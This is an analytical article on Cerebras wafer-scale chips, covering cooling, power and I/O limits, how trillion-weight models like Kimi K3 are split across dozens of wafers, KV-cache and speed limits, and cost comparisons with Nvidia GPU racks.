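A WSE-3 turns about 25 kW into heat, or a little over 50 watts per square centimetre. An H100, which draws up to 700 watts, produces more heat for its area, but the wafer is hard to cool because of its size. The spreaders that cool H100s in some air-cooled servers contain a fluid that evaporates over the hot chip, condenses elsewhere and flows back. A spreader like this would dry out on a wafer 21.5 cm wide because the fluid couldn't return in time.

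Cerebras therefore cools the wafer with water flowing through a copper plate. The silicon and the circuit board behind it expand by different amounts as they warm up, and the difference is enough to crack a conventional package of this size. The company developed a flexible connector to go between them. The copper plate presses against the wafer without being fixed to it, so the two can slide against each other.

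The system needs about 100 litres of cooling water per minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks, and the water has to arrive at about 21°C. Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C, so outside air can often cool it. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma uses a large refrigeration plant instead.

Supplying the wafer with electricity is also hard. It runs at about one volt, so 25 kW requires around 25,000 amperes, and the heat lost in the wiring rises with the square of the current. For the Turbo, which needs nearly twice the current, Cerebras moved the last power converters to within 0.5 mm of the wafer. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) puts the usual distance on a graphics board at about 50 mm.

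### Narrow links to the outside

Data moves on and off a WSE-3 at 150 GB per second, a sixth of the rate at which a single Nvidia Blackwell chip exchanges data with others in its rack. At that speed, loading the 500 GB of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits takes 3.3 seconds. Doing this for every token would be too slow for conversation, so the weights have to stay on the wafers. The external memory that Cerebras announced in 2021 makes more sense for training, where the chip can use each weight for a large amount of text before fetching the next.

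Nvidia's chips carry 130 times as much data per millimetre of edge as Cerebras's chip. Cerebras's links are narrow because of the way it makes the chip. All 84 rectangles have to be identical for their wires to meet, so any circuit for outside links would appear in every one of them. Only 34 of the rectangles are on the edge of the grid. In the other 50, the link circuits could not connect to anything outside the chip, and they would waste silicon and block the paths between cores. Cerebras could put the circuits only at the edge by switching masks partway through, but Xie and colleagues consider this impractical because the rectangles might no longer connect reliably.

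Cerebras argues that language models don't need wider links, because a model spread over several wafers sends only small intermediate results from one to the next. This is reasonable for the amount of data, but each transfer also adds a delay. The CS-4 reduces this delay from 5 microseconds to 2 when the wafers are directly connected, or to 3 through a network switch.

### Other ways to bring memory and arithmetic together

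The main alternative is a rack of graphics chips. Their memory is slower than a wafer's but holds more, and the chips are linked closely enough to share the work within each layer of a model. Nvidia's Rubin rack has 72 chips and about 5,000 internal cables, which carry 260 TB per second in total. Cerebras compares this with 53.5 PB per second between the cores of one Turbo, about 200 times as much. But the Cerebras figure is the total for hundreds of thousands of short connections between neighbouring cores, and data crossing the wafer has to pass through hundreds of them in turn.

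The startup Groq also keeps weights in SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. The latest version holds about 500 megabytes, so matching one wafer's memory would take 88 chips. Each chip's external links carry about 1.2 TB per second, eight times as much as those of an entire WSE-3, so Groq's chips are much easier to combine in large numbers. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired people from the company in a deal worth $20 billion, according to *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026). Nvidia now plans to use Groq chips alongside its own graphics chips, which supply the memory capacity that SRAM lacks.

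Some products are as big as a wafer but consist of separate chips. Tesla's Dojo tile, announced in 2021, has 25 processors in a five-by-five grid. TSMC offers a similar method to other companies under the name system-on-wafer. The manufacturer can test the chips first and mount only the good ones, so the design doesn't have to tolerate a defect anywhere on the wafer. It can also combine different kinds of chip, including memory, which Cerebras's identical rectangles don't allow. But data has to cross from chip to chip, which generally takes more energy than moving it within one piece of silicon. SIGOPS expects TSMC's method to support tens of terabytes of memory on one wafer-sized system in 2027, several hundred times what a WSE-3 holds.

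### Planned remedies

Cerebras plans to add memory in its CS-6 system by stacking DRAM on the wafer, with dense connections between the two. The company says this would let it run a given model on about a tenth as much equipment. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that Cerebras would also reduce the SRAM to make room for more arithmetic units. Work on the CS-6 began in 2024, but the company has given no release date. Manufacturers already bond wafers together and then cut them into chips, but bonding two wafers that have to stay whole is harder, because they must remain aligned and intact across their full width as they heat up.

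To address the narrow links, Cerebras is working with the optical technology company Ranovus on a second wafer that would sit against the processor and send data out as light, so data could leave from the whole surface instead of only the edge. This is still a concept. Optical parts are sensitive to temperature, and these would be pressed against a very hot chip. Cerebras says it is developing the optical links for scientific computing and doesn't need them for language models.

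Cerebras aims to release the CS-5, which will have a new wafer, in 2027. The company is targeting up to 5,000 tokens per second per user on the largest models, but has not said how much memory the wafer will hold.

A remedy closer to practical use is to divide the work between different machines. Graphics chips or similar processors with HBM can process a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and pass the results to the wafers, which then generate the answer. Cerebras designed the CS-4 to work this way with systems from AMD and Amazon. Xie and colleagues suggest that attention, and with it the KV cache, could also stay on the machines with HBM, so that the wafers need to hold only the rest of the model. Dividing the work makes the system less flexible, because an operator has to decide how many machines of each kind to buy before knowing how long users' prompts and answers will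 be.

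## Fitting a trillion weights onto wafer-scale chips

A trillion-weight model can run on wafer-scale chips, and Cerebras has been running one for business customers since May 2026. Each wafer has only 44 GB of memory, so a trillion weights at 4 bits each need 12 wafers. A working system needs more, partly to hold users' KV caches and partly because a model's layers don't divide neatly into wafer-sized pieces.

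### The minimum number of wafers

The number of wafers needed for the weights alone depends on precision.

| Bits per weight | Weights per wafer | Wafers for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 billion | 12 |
| 8 | 44 billion | 23 |
| 16 | 22 billion | 46 |

Twelve wafers have 528 GB of memory, so a trillion 4-bit weights, which take up 500 GB, leave only 28 GB for everything else. Cerebras uses about 20 of its CS-3 systems to run Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, according to VentureBeat (2026). Each CS-3 contains one wafer, so together they have about 880 GB, which leaves about 380 GB after the weights. Cerebras stores this model's weights at 4 bits but does the arithmetic at 16 bits (Cerebras, 2026), so the more precise arithmetic doesn't increase the number of wafers.

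A large model needs far fewer graphics chips than wafers. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. K3's weights alone would take up at least 32 wafers.

### Placing Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Chieng, who works at Cerebras, explains how the company would divide K3 among its wafers. The example rounds the model up to 3 trillion weights, stores them at 4 bits, and assumes that requests average 256,000 tokens. The first step is to find the size of a layer:

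3 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.5 TB

1.5 TB ÷ 93 layers ≈ 16 GB per layer

Two layers would fit on a wafer with 12 GB to spare, but K3's two kinds of layer have different memory needs. The 24 full-attention layers need a KV cache that grows with every token of every open request. The other 69 use linear attention, the less demanding kind whose working memory stays the same size. (Chieng calls the full-attention layers "dense", but this has nothing to do with dense models. K3 is sparse.)

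Chieng puts two linear-attention layers on each wafer. A full-attention layer gets a wafer to itself, which leaves 28 GB for the KV cache:

69 linear-attention layers ÷ 2 per wafer → 35 wafers

24 full-attention layers ÷ 1 per wafer → 24 wafers

35 + 24 = 59 wafers

The weights alone would fit on 35 wafers if software could pack them without gaps. Storing the KV cache and keeping each layer on a single wafer takes another 24, for a total of 59.

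The count also doesn't account for the order of the layers. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. Almost every full-attention layer therefore follows three linear-attention layers, which can't be divided evenly into pairs. To use only 59 wafers, Cerebras would have to pair some linear-attention layers from opposite sides of a full-attention layer, and each token would pass through those wafers twice. If every wafer held only consecutive layers, the same rules would give 70 wafers. Chieng presents the layout as an illustration and says that Cerebras divides models much more finely in production, so 59 is a reasonable rough estimate but probably not the exact number in use.

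### One request in the pipeline

The wafers form a pipeline. Each wafer runs its own layers and sends the resulting list of numbers to the next. The last wafer produces a new token, which goes back to the first wafer to start the next cycle.

Very little data crosses from one wafer to the next. K3's list has 7,168 numbers, according to Moonshot AI, which is about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Unusually, a layer in K3 can also use the saved results of earlier blocks of layers. According to vLLM, there are at most eight saved results plus the current one, so a wafer may have to pass on nine lists, or about 130 kilobytes. The faster WSE-3 Turbo wafer can send that much in 0.4 microseconds. The fixed delay of each hop is longer, at about 2 microseconds, and adds up to 118 microseconds over the 59 hops for each token.

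Moving a trillion weights through a single wafer instead would take the 3.3 seconds per token mentioned earlier, roughly a tenth of the pace of speech. Six wafers could hold about half the weights while the rest arrived over six links at once. Each token would still take at least a quarter of a second. That is about as fast as a person talks, so someone who wanted only human speed could use fewer wafers than it takes to hold all the weights. However, it is 250 times slower than K2.6 has run with all its weights in place.

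Cerebras also keeps all of a layer's experts on the same wafer. A sparse model chooses its experts separately for each token and each layer, so splitting a layer's experts across wafers would constantly send tokens to another wafer and back. At 3 microseconds per trip through a network switch, two extra trips in each of K3's 93 layers would add 558 microseconds per token, almost five times the delay of the whole pipeline. Xie and colleagues conclude that dividing a model by layers is the only workable arrangement on these machines.

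### Many requests at once

A model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so a single request in the pipeline keeps only one of the 59 wafers busy at a time. An AI running by itself on this system would therefore use less than 2% of the hardware at any moment.

The solution is to fill the pipeline with requests from other users. While the third wafer works on a token for user A, the second works on one for user B and the first on one for user C. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, compared this in an interview with VentureBeat to people queuing for bagels. Each user still gets tokens as quickly as if no one else were using the machine. At 1,000 tokens per second each, 59 users would receive 59,000 tokens per second in total.

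Each wafer can also process several requests together, in what Chieng calls a micro-batch. The number of requests in progress is then:

requests in progress ≈ number of stages × requests per micro-batch

A larger micro-batch increases the machine's total output but slows responses to each user. Wafers gain less from grouping requests than graphics chips do, because reading weights doesn't limit their speed. Requests in a micro-batch can still share some fixed delays, such as the time messages take to cross the wafer.

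### How many users the KV cache allows

Each open request needs memory on the wafers while the model writes its answer. K3 stores a compressed record of each token in each full-attention layer. Its published settings, as SemiAnalysis lists them, imply that each record holds 576 numbers, 512 for the content and 64 for an additional component. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports a cache of 8,064 bytes per token for Kimi-Linear, a smaller model with the same kinds of attention, which is also 576 16-bit numbers in each of its seven full-attention layers.

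With 8 bits per number, as in Chieng's example, the limit for K3 is:

256,000 tokens × 576 bytes ≈ 147 megabytes per request per layer

28 GB ÷ 147 megabytes ≈ 190 requests

Each of the 24 full-attention wafers has to hold a share of every request, so the whole 59-wafer system can handle at most 190 requests at once. At that limit, each wafer has about three requests to work on at a time.

The system has room for fewer requests as texts get longer. At K3's maximum of a million tokens per request, it can hold only 48. Keeping all 59 wafers busy would take at least one request per wafer, so some would be idle. Dividing the model into finer stages makes this worse, because more stages need more requests to fill them.

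For short texts, the linear-attention layers may set the limit instead. Chieng treats their memory needs as negligible, but according to vLLM, the fixed block in one such layer is as large as the cache for a few thousand tokens, which is a few megabytes per layer for each request. A wafer with two of these layers has 12 GB left, enough for perhaps a thousand requests or more, so the full-attention wafers run out of memory first for longer texts.

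An AI agent often pauses while a program runs or a person replies, and its KV cache can be moved off the wafers during the pause. Xie and colleagues report that each CS-3 has a separate server with 6 TB of ordinary memory for storing these caches. At the CS-3's link speed, reloading one wafer's 147 MB share of a cache takes about a millisecond, and all 24 wafers can do this at once. The limit of 190 therefore applies to requests for which the model is actively writing, and the number of open conversations can be much larger.

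### The speed limit for a trillion-weight model

Adding wafers to a pipeline doesn't make a single request faster. Twelve WSE-3 wafers can together read 252 petabytes per second, but a request is on only one wafer at a time, so it benefits from 21 petabytes per second.

For a dense trillion-weight model at 4 bits, reading all the weights at 21 petabytes per second takes 24 microseconds. The arithmetic takes longer. At the WSE-3's estimated dense speed, 2 × 10¹² operations take 128 microseconds. If the wafers read and calculate at the same time, only the longer of the two counts. Twelve hops at the CS-3's delay of 5 microseconds add another 60:

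128 + 60 = 188 microseconds per token ≈ 5,300 tokens per second

A sparse model with 32 billion active weights needs only about 4 microseconds of arithmetic but still needs the same number of hops. The table compares the two models on 12 wafers of each type, using a delay of 2 microseconds per hop for the Turbo.

| Model and wafer | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Hops (microseconds) | Limit (tokens per second) |
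|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, WSE-3 | 128 | 60 | 5,300 |
| Sparse, WSE-3 | 4 | 60 | 15,600 |
| Dense, WSE-3 Turbo | 64 | 24 | 11,400 |
| Sparse, WSE-3 Turbo | 2 | 24 | 38,000 |

Sparsity reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 31 but raises the speed limit only about threefold, because the hops take up most of the remaining time. The sparse figures assume that each expert's weights are spread over the whole wafer, so that all the cores share the work. If each expert had its own small group of cores, most of the cores would be idle for any given token.

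These limits leave out attention and the time messages take to cross a wafer, a serious omission. They also assume one token per trip through the pipeline, but speculative decoding can produce more. A small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping the guesses up to the first mistake. Using this method on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens on predictable tasks such as programming, but only 2.6 on creative writing.

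### Measured speeds and company claims

The best evidence that a trillion-weight model runs well on wafers is a test of K2.6 in which Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on 6 May 2026. Cerebras reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used graphics chips, and 23 times as fast as the median service. Those ratios imply about 146 tokens per second for the next-fastest service and 43 for the median.

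Artificial Analysis also timed complete responses to a 10,000-token prompt. Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read the prompt, reason and write a 500-token answer, while Moonshot AI's own service took 163.7 seconds. The 29-fold difference reflects the slowness of Moonshot AI's service as much as the speed of the wafers, since the closest competitor took only a little over six times as long as Cerebras. The test used a private connection, so customers on a busy system might see lower speeds. At the time, Cerebras offered K2.6 only in trials for large companies. Wang told VentureBeat that the company was short of capacity and couldn't serve six other large models at the same time.

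The measured speed is far below the theoretical limit. At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,020 microseconds. Twenty hops at 5 microseconds each account for 100 microseconds, and the arithmetic for about 4. Cerebras also used speculative decoding, so a full pass through the pipeline must have taken longer than 1,020 microseconds. At least nine-tenths of the time therefore went elsewhere, most likely to attention and communication within each wafer. The 8-billion-weight model that SIGOPS describes took 370 microseconds per token on a single older wafer, with no hops. Faster links between wafers would help large models only a little until Cerebras reduces these other delays.

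The other published speeds come from Cerebras itself.

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion weights | 981 | Test by Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | up to 750 | Company figure for a service in limited preview |
| Models with several trillion weights, on the Turbo | 1,000 to 2,000 or more | Company statement |
| Models with over 10 trillion weights, on the CS-4 | over 1,000 | Company extrapolation from its own tests |

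GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's strongest models when its fast version appeared in August 2026. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that the fast version keeps its weights on the wafers and passes tokens through a pipeline, as K2.6 does. In Cerebras's own tests, it answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in just over 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took more than 78. That comparison doesn't isolate the speed of the hardware, because the models also differ in other ways, such as how much each one writes before answering.

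Comparing the fast and standard versions of Sol is more informative. The Next Web says the fast version runs roughly 14 times faster, but Er reports that it finished a set of office and professional tasks only 5.6 times faster. Other parts of the work, such as running programs and opening files, presumably took as long as before.

Cerebras's claim for models above 10 trillion weights is harder to judge. At 4 bits, 10 trillion weights need at least 114 wafers, and 114 hops at 2 microseconds take 228 microseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, each token can take 1,000 microseconds, so the hops leave enough time for the rest of the work if the model is sparse. Layer size may be a bigger problem. A wafer can hold at most 88 billion weights, so a 10-trillion-weight model would need at least 114 layers to fit each layer on one wafer, compared with K3's 93. With fewer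 layers, Cerebras would have to split some of them between wafers, which would add trips that its current arrangement avoids.

### The objection from large models and long texts

Some analysts thought the design was unsuited to models of this size. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), argued that Cerebras's chips are incredibly fast while everything fits in their memory, but stop making much sense once it doesn't. He thought a growing KV cache was more likely to cause this problem than a bigger model. Xie and colleagues made a similar argument on 13 May 2026. The largest model Cerebras then offered as a regular service had 120 billion weights, and the company had never put Kimi K2 on its public cloud. Xie and colleagues thought newer cache compression might make models above a trillion weights attractive, but doubted that Cerebras could serve them economically with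 long texts.

Cerebras announced the K2.6 result less than a week later. K2.6's weights take up more than 11 times the memory of one wafer, yet the model ran several times faster than on any competing service. A model too large for one wafer evidently keeps the speed advantage, because little data has to move between wafers.

The argument about long texts was stronger for older models. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that one request of 128,000 tokens needs 66 GB of cache with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024. That would fill one and a half wafers. K3 has seven times as many weights but needs only 3.5 GB for the same text at the same precision, or half that with an 8-bit cache, because it stores compressed records in only 24 of its layers. Developers made these changes to save memory on every kind of chip, but wafers benefit most because they have the least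 memory to spare.

Long requests are common. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from programming agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Nearly half were over 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service at the time. By the calculation above, K3's 59 wafers could process about 500 requests of the median length at once, enough to fill the pipeline several times over.

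Graphics chips can still hold many more requests than wafers. The Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's example has 13.4 TB of memory, and K3's weights leave about 12 TB of it free. That is enough for about 3,400 requests of 256,000 tokens, 18 times as many as the 59 wafers can hold, though the rack would write each answer much more slowly. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers to handle a text of a million tokens and about 40 for 256 requests. They expect OpenAI to limit Sol to 256,000 tokens on wafers to save memory, although the model can accept a million.

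Thompson also doubts that agents will need so much speed. He expects most of them eventually to work without a person waiting, and thinks their operators will then prefer large amounts of cheap memory to fast answers. This seems plausible for routine work that can run overnight, but less so where agents compete or where each step of a long project depends on the one before. On the technical part of his objection, K3's figures show that long texts fit on wafer-scale chips, but for far fewer users than on graphics chips. Whether enough customers will pay for the speed depends on what it costs.

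### Brain-based estimates converted into wafers

Storing the weights of a human-scale system would take anywhere from less than one wafer to thousands, depending on the estimate of how many weights it needs. The table assumes each weight is stored in 4 bits and counts only the memory for the weights. Ranges of weights reflect the two conversion rates used earlier, 3.6 and 2 bits of information per weight.

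| Basis of the estimate | Weights | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, what adults remember | 0.28 to 0.5 billion | 1 |
| Byrnes, original limit | 22 to 40 billion | 1 |
| Byrnes, revised limit | 220 to 400 billion | 3 to 5 |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 12 |
| Cannell, brain's capacity | 22 to 40 trillion | 250 to 455 |
| One weight per synapse | 100 trillion | about 1,140 |
| Synapse sizes across mammals | 53 to 170 trillion | about 600 to 1,930 |
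| Bartol and colleagues, 4.7 bits per synapse | 130 to 235 trillion | about 1,480 to 2,670 |
| Cotra, central estimate | hundreds of trillions | over 2,000 |

By Landauer's estimate, one wafer could store the memories of at least 170 adults. If Byrnes's revised limit is right, a human-capable system would need fewer wafers than Cerebras uses for K2.6. The K3 layout needs about 1.7 times the minimum number of wafers, and at that ratio 100 trillion weights would take about 1,900 wafers.

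Cerebras says the CS-4 supports models with more than 50 trillion weights, according to The Next Web. Such a model would need at least 569 wafers, or 190 of the company's three-wafer racks, and nobody has demonstrated a system of that size running one model. A brain-sized model of 100 trillion weights would need more than 1,100 layers, about 12 times as many as K3, to avoid splitting any layer.

Such a model might still run at the speed of human thought. If it were dense, each token would take 6.4 milliseconds of arithmetic on Turbo wafers and 2.3 milliseconds of hops, which would limit it to about 115 tokens per second. K2.6 ran at roughly a tenth of its theoretical limit on 20 wafers. If the brain-sized model also ran at a tenth of its limit, it would produce about 12 tokens per second, within the range of 10 to 15 assumed earlier for human thought.

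## What very large models cost and when they pay

A rack of graphics chips serving many users can generate a million tokens for well under a dollar in hardware and electricity. If the rack serves only one person, a million tokens cost about $300. Wafer-scale chips are much faster, and with enough users they can generate a million tokens for a few dollars.

### What each part of a model costs

The number of active weights determines how much arithmetic the chips do per token. A dense trillion-weight model needs 31 times as much as Kimi K2, so it costs far more to run whenever arithmetic is the bottleneck. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck while a model reads a prompt, because the chips can process thousands of prompt tokens each time they read the weights. Epoch AI calculates that an 8,000-token prompt for Kimi K2.6 takes its example rack about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user, while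 reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch.

A model's total number of weights determines how much memory the operator has to buy. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, notes that K3 is cheaper than its American rivals but still needs substantial hardware. A company that wants its own copy has to buy 1.4 TB of fast memory for the weights, even if only one employee uses it.

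Long texts need more hardware per token because of the KV cache. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, but by Epoch AI's estimates, each token written takes 40 times as much hardware. This is because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the prompt does, and because the chips have to read every user's cache at every step. At 128,000 tokens, a K2.6 cache takes up about 4.5 GB, so reading the caches of 111 users takes as long as reading all trillion weights. With 8,000-token prompts, reading the caches takes that long only when there are about 1,800 users.

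Agents often resend the same long text with a little added. Keeping the cache between requests makes reading this text much cheaper, but generating output is still expensive.

### How a batch spreads the cost

A full rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $143 an hour, excluding the building, staff and idle time. Xie and colleagues count 16 chips in a rack as about $1 million of hardware, which makes a full rack about $4.5 million, or $128 an hour over four years of continuous use. Electricity adds $15 an hour if the rack draws 150 kW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

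The table applies that cost to K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. It uses Epoch AI's corrections for real machines, including the 5-millisecond delay per step, and leaves out speculative decoding.

| Users in the batch | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 127 | $314 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 126 | $32 |
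| 100 | 8.1 | 124 | $3.20 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 105 | $0.38 |
| 4,000 | 14.3 | 70 | $0.14 |

Serving a hundred users instead of one makes each step only 2% longer, so the cost per token falls almost a hundredfold. Adding more users after that saves less, because the chips spend more of their time on caches and prompts. The single user's cost is somewhat overstated, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips read all the weights at every step. If they read only the active ones, the user would get about 195 tokens per second and a million tokens would cost about $200. Most of each step would then be the fixed delay, which sparsity does not reduce.

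Speculative decoding reduces these costs further. Epoch AI estimates that it triples the speed of generating tokens but raises a rack's total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prompt processing. With speculative decoding, a full rack generates about 400,000 tokens per second, at 10 cents per million tokens.

Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys customers about 25 million tokens written by K2.6, with the accompanying prompts apparently included in the price. That is $12 per million, at least 30 times the hardware cost in the table's last two rows. The difference is probably too large to be mostly profit. Operators also have to pay for buildings, staff and spare racks for the busiest hours, and many requests are much longer than 8,000 tokens.

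### How large a model a rack can serve

In a busy service, extra total weights add little to the cost of each token as long as they fit in memory the operator already has. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, therefore expects developers to keep making their largest models bigger until the racks can't serve them at a reasonable speed. The limit he proposes is:

total weights ≈ racks × bytes of memory per rack ÷ 2 × 8 ÷ bits per weight

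If half of the memory is reserved for users' KV caches, two of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 14 TB each, can hold about 28 trillion weights at 4 bits.

The number of racks depends on the speed that users will accept. Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each request, counting only the time to read memory, which might mean 60 in practice. He assumes that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. The racks form a pipeline, and a request has to wait while each one reads its half-memory of weights. Over the whole pipeline, it also waits for the equivalent of one rack's caches. If a rack takes T milliseconds to read its entire memory, the condition is:

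(racks + 1) × T ÷ 2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read all its memory, so a model can span two racks and still meet the target. The newer GB300 has about 50% more memory but the same bandwidth, so the read takes 36 milliseconds and the model can use only one rack. This limits the GB300 to 20 trillion weights, fewer than the GB200 allows. Nvidia's Rubin chips read their memory in about 13 milliseconds, which allows four racks.

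Nesov then estimates how large a model each year's training budget would favour.

| Year | Active weights | Total weights | Limit from rack memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

All three projections are below the memory limit, so training computation constrains model size. The jump in 2028 comes mostly from sparsity. Nesov assumes that models use one weight in eight until 2027 and one in 30 from 2028, when much larger racks should be in wide use.

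Nesov projects that the price per million tokens read will rise from $10 for the 2026 model to about $33 for the 2028 model. The price rises much less than the size because the 2028 model has 24 times as many total weights but only six times as many active weights, and he expects arithmetic to become 1.8 times cheaper.

Lack of training text is a serious problem for the 2028 figure. At that sparsity, Nesov's preferred ratio is 240 training tokens per active weight, so the training budget would suit 3.7 trillion active weights and 900 trillion tokens. He assumes only 200 trillion different tokens exist. To make up for the 4.5-fold shortfall, he multiplies the number of active weights by 2.1 and has the model read all the text 2.1 times. More than half of the projected size is therefore a way to use the training budget despite the shortage of text, and it is unclear how much ability the extra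 weights would add.

The assumption about sparsity has the same weakness. Sparser models need more text to benefit from their extra weights, and Nesov agrees that high sparsity helps less when text is scarce. One critic pointed out that a model with unlimited data and unlimited sparsity would amount to a giant lookup table, so we may learn little about real models from results that improve without end as sparsity rises. Another critic cited newer experiments in which the best amount of text per weight rises with the training budget, which would favour smaller models.

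The hardware might also be late. The 2028 limit assumes four of Nvidia's planned Kyber racks, each with about 110 TB of memory. Four ordinary Rubin racks could hold only 83 trillion weights while meeting the same speed target, about a third of the projected model. But the limit might be too low, because it assumes that all of a layer's experts stay within one rack, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already served a model without that restriction.

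The memory limit seems to be a sound estimate of how large a model operators could serve at that speed. The projections are much less certain. Kimi K3 is only about a tenth the size of the limit for two GB200 racks, and 10 trillion weights is within outsiders' very wide estimates for the best closed models. A model of 240 trillion weights would be a poor fit for wafers because it would need over 2,700 of them with today's memory.

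### The cost of a 59-wafer system

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3, including the server that stores idle caches, cost $450,000. Their estimate was $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025. The wafer costs only about $20,000, but the custom masks and cooling are expensive, and the modules that deliver power to the wafer may cost nearly as much as the silicon work. Cerebras also assembles the systems itself.

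Customers pay more than the cost of parts. Xie and colleagues compare one wafer with about $1 million of Nvidia hardware. They also say that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks, which comes to roughly $1 million per system. In their article on the CS-4, they put 40 systems at "over $20M", or over $500,000 each, so the true price could be lower than $1 million.

Chieng's layout for Kimi K3 has 59 wafers. The table below assumes four years of continuous use, 25 kW per wafer, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 1,000 tokens per second for each user. K2.6 ran at about that speed on CS-3 systems, but K3 is larger, so the speed may be optimistic on that hardware. The faster Turbo wafers cost about the same, and their extra electricity would add roughly $100 an hour.

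| | At the cost of parts | At $1 million per system |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $26.6 million | $59 million |
| Cost per hour | $905 | $1,830 |
| Hourly cost per user, 59 users | $15 | $31 |
| Hourly cost per user, 190 users | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| Cost per million tokens, 1 user | $250 | $510 |
| Cost per million tokens, 59 users | $4.30 | $8.60 |
| Cost per million tokens, 190 users | $1.30 | $2.70 |

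Fifty-nine users are enough to keep every wafer busy, and memory can hold at most 190 users with texts of 256,000 tokens each. The figures for 190 users are a best case, since each user would probably get less than 1,000 tokens per second. The costs also leave out the machines that process the prompts.

A GB300 rack could serve 1,000 requests of the same length at once. At each step it would read 1.4 TB of weights and 3.5 TB of caches, which takes about 34 milliseconds with Epoch AI's corrections. Each user would get about 30 tokens per second, at a cost of 14 cents an hour or $1.30 per million tokens. At customer prices, the wafers cost two to six times as much per token as the rack and are about 33 times as fast. Cerebras's speeds already include speculative decoding, but this estimate for the rack does not, so the real difference in cost is probably at least twice as large.

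Wafers compare better with graphics chips for customers who need high speed. In the vLLM developers' test, 16 GB300 chips ran K3 at 370 tokens per second for a single user. By the same accounting, those chips cost about $32 an hour, or $24 per million tokens. A user sharing the 59 wafers would pay about the same per hour and get almost three times the speed. The wafers' real advantage is smaller, because a few more people could share the 16 chips without slowing them much. Still, wafers become competitive at speeds where graphics chips can serve only a few people, since graphics chips are cheap mainly when they serve many people slowly.

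Graphics chips have been improving quickly too. Xie and colleagues report that GB300 racks produce 20 times as many tokens as the older H100 chips when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as many when each gets 120.

### What buyers pay for speed

Some customers pay a lot for a modest increase in speed. By May 2026, Xie and colleagues measured about 70 tokens per second in the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 in standard mode. Buyers were therefore paying six times the price for 1.75 times the speed, whereas fast mode had originally been 2.5 times as fast. Their company, SemiAnalysis, had spent 80% of its April AI budget on fast mode, and many of its engineers refused to switch to the more capable Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. SemiAnalysis is only one company, and its business is analysing AI hardware, but it was spending its own money.

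OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is the largest purchase of fast inference. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras will install in parts between 2026 and 2028. Each part has a term of three to four years, and OpenAI may buy another 1,250 megawatts. Cerebras (2026) values the first 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion.

At 25 kW each, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 CS-3 systems, enough for about 500 copies of the 59-wafer layout. The contract would then be worth about $670,000 per wafer. If Cerebras installs only Turbo wafers, at about 43 kW each, the same power could run around 17,000 of them, and the contract would be worth $1.15 million per wafer. Cooling also uses some of the power, so the real number of wafers should be lower and the payment per wafer higher. Both figures are well above the cost of parts, but Cerebras also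 has to run the systems for years.

The price is harder to interpret because OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and may become a shareholder. The loan carries 6% interest, and Cerebras can repay it in computing capacity. OpenAI also received the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, though most of that right depends on further deliveries and purchases. Xie and colleagues calculate that the shares could be worth up to $2.74 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation, equivalent to a discount of roughly 10% on what OpenAI is expected to pay.

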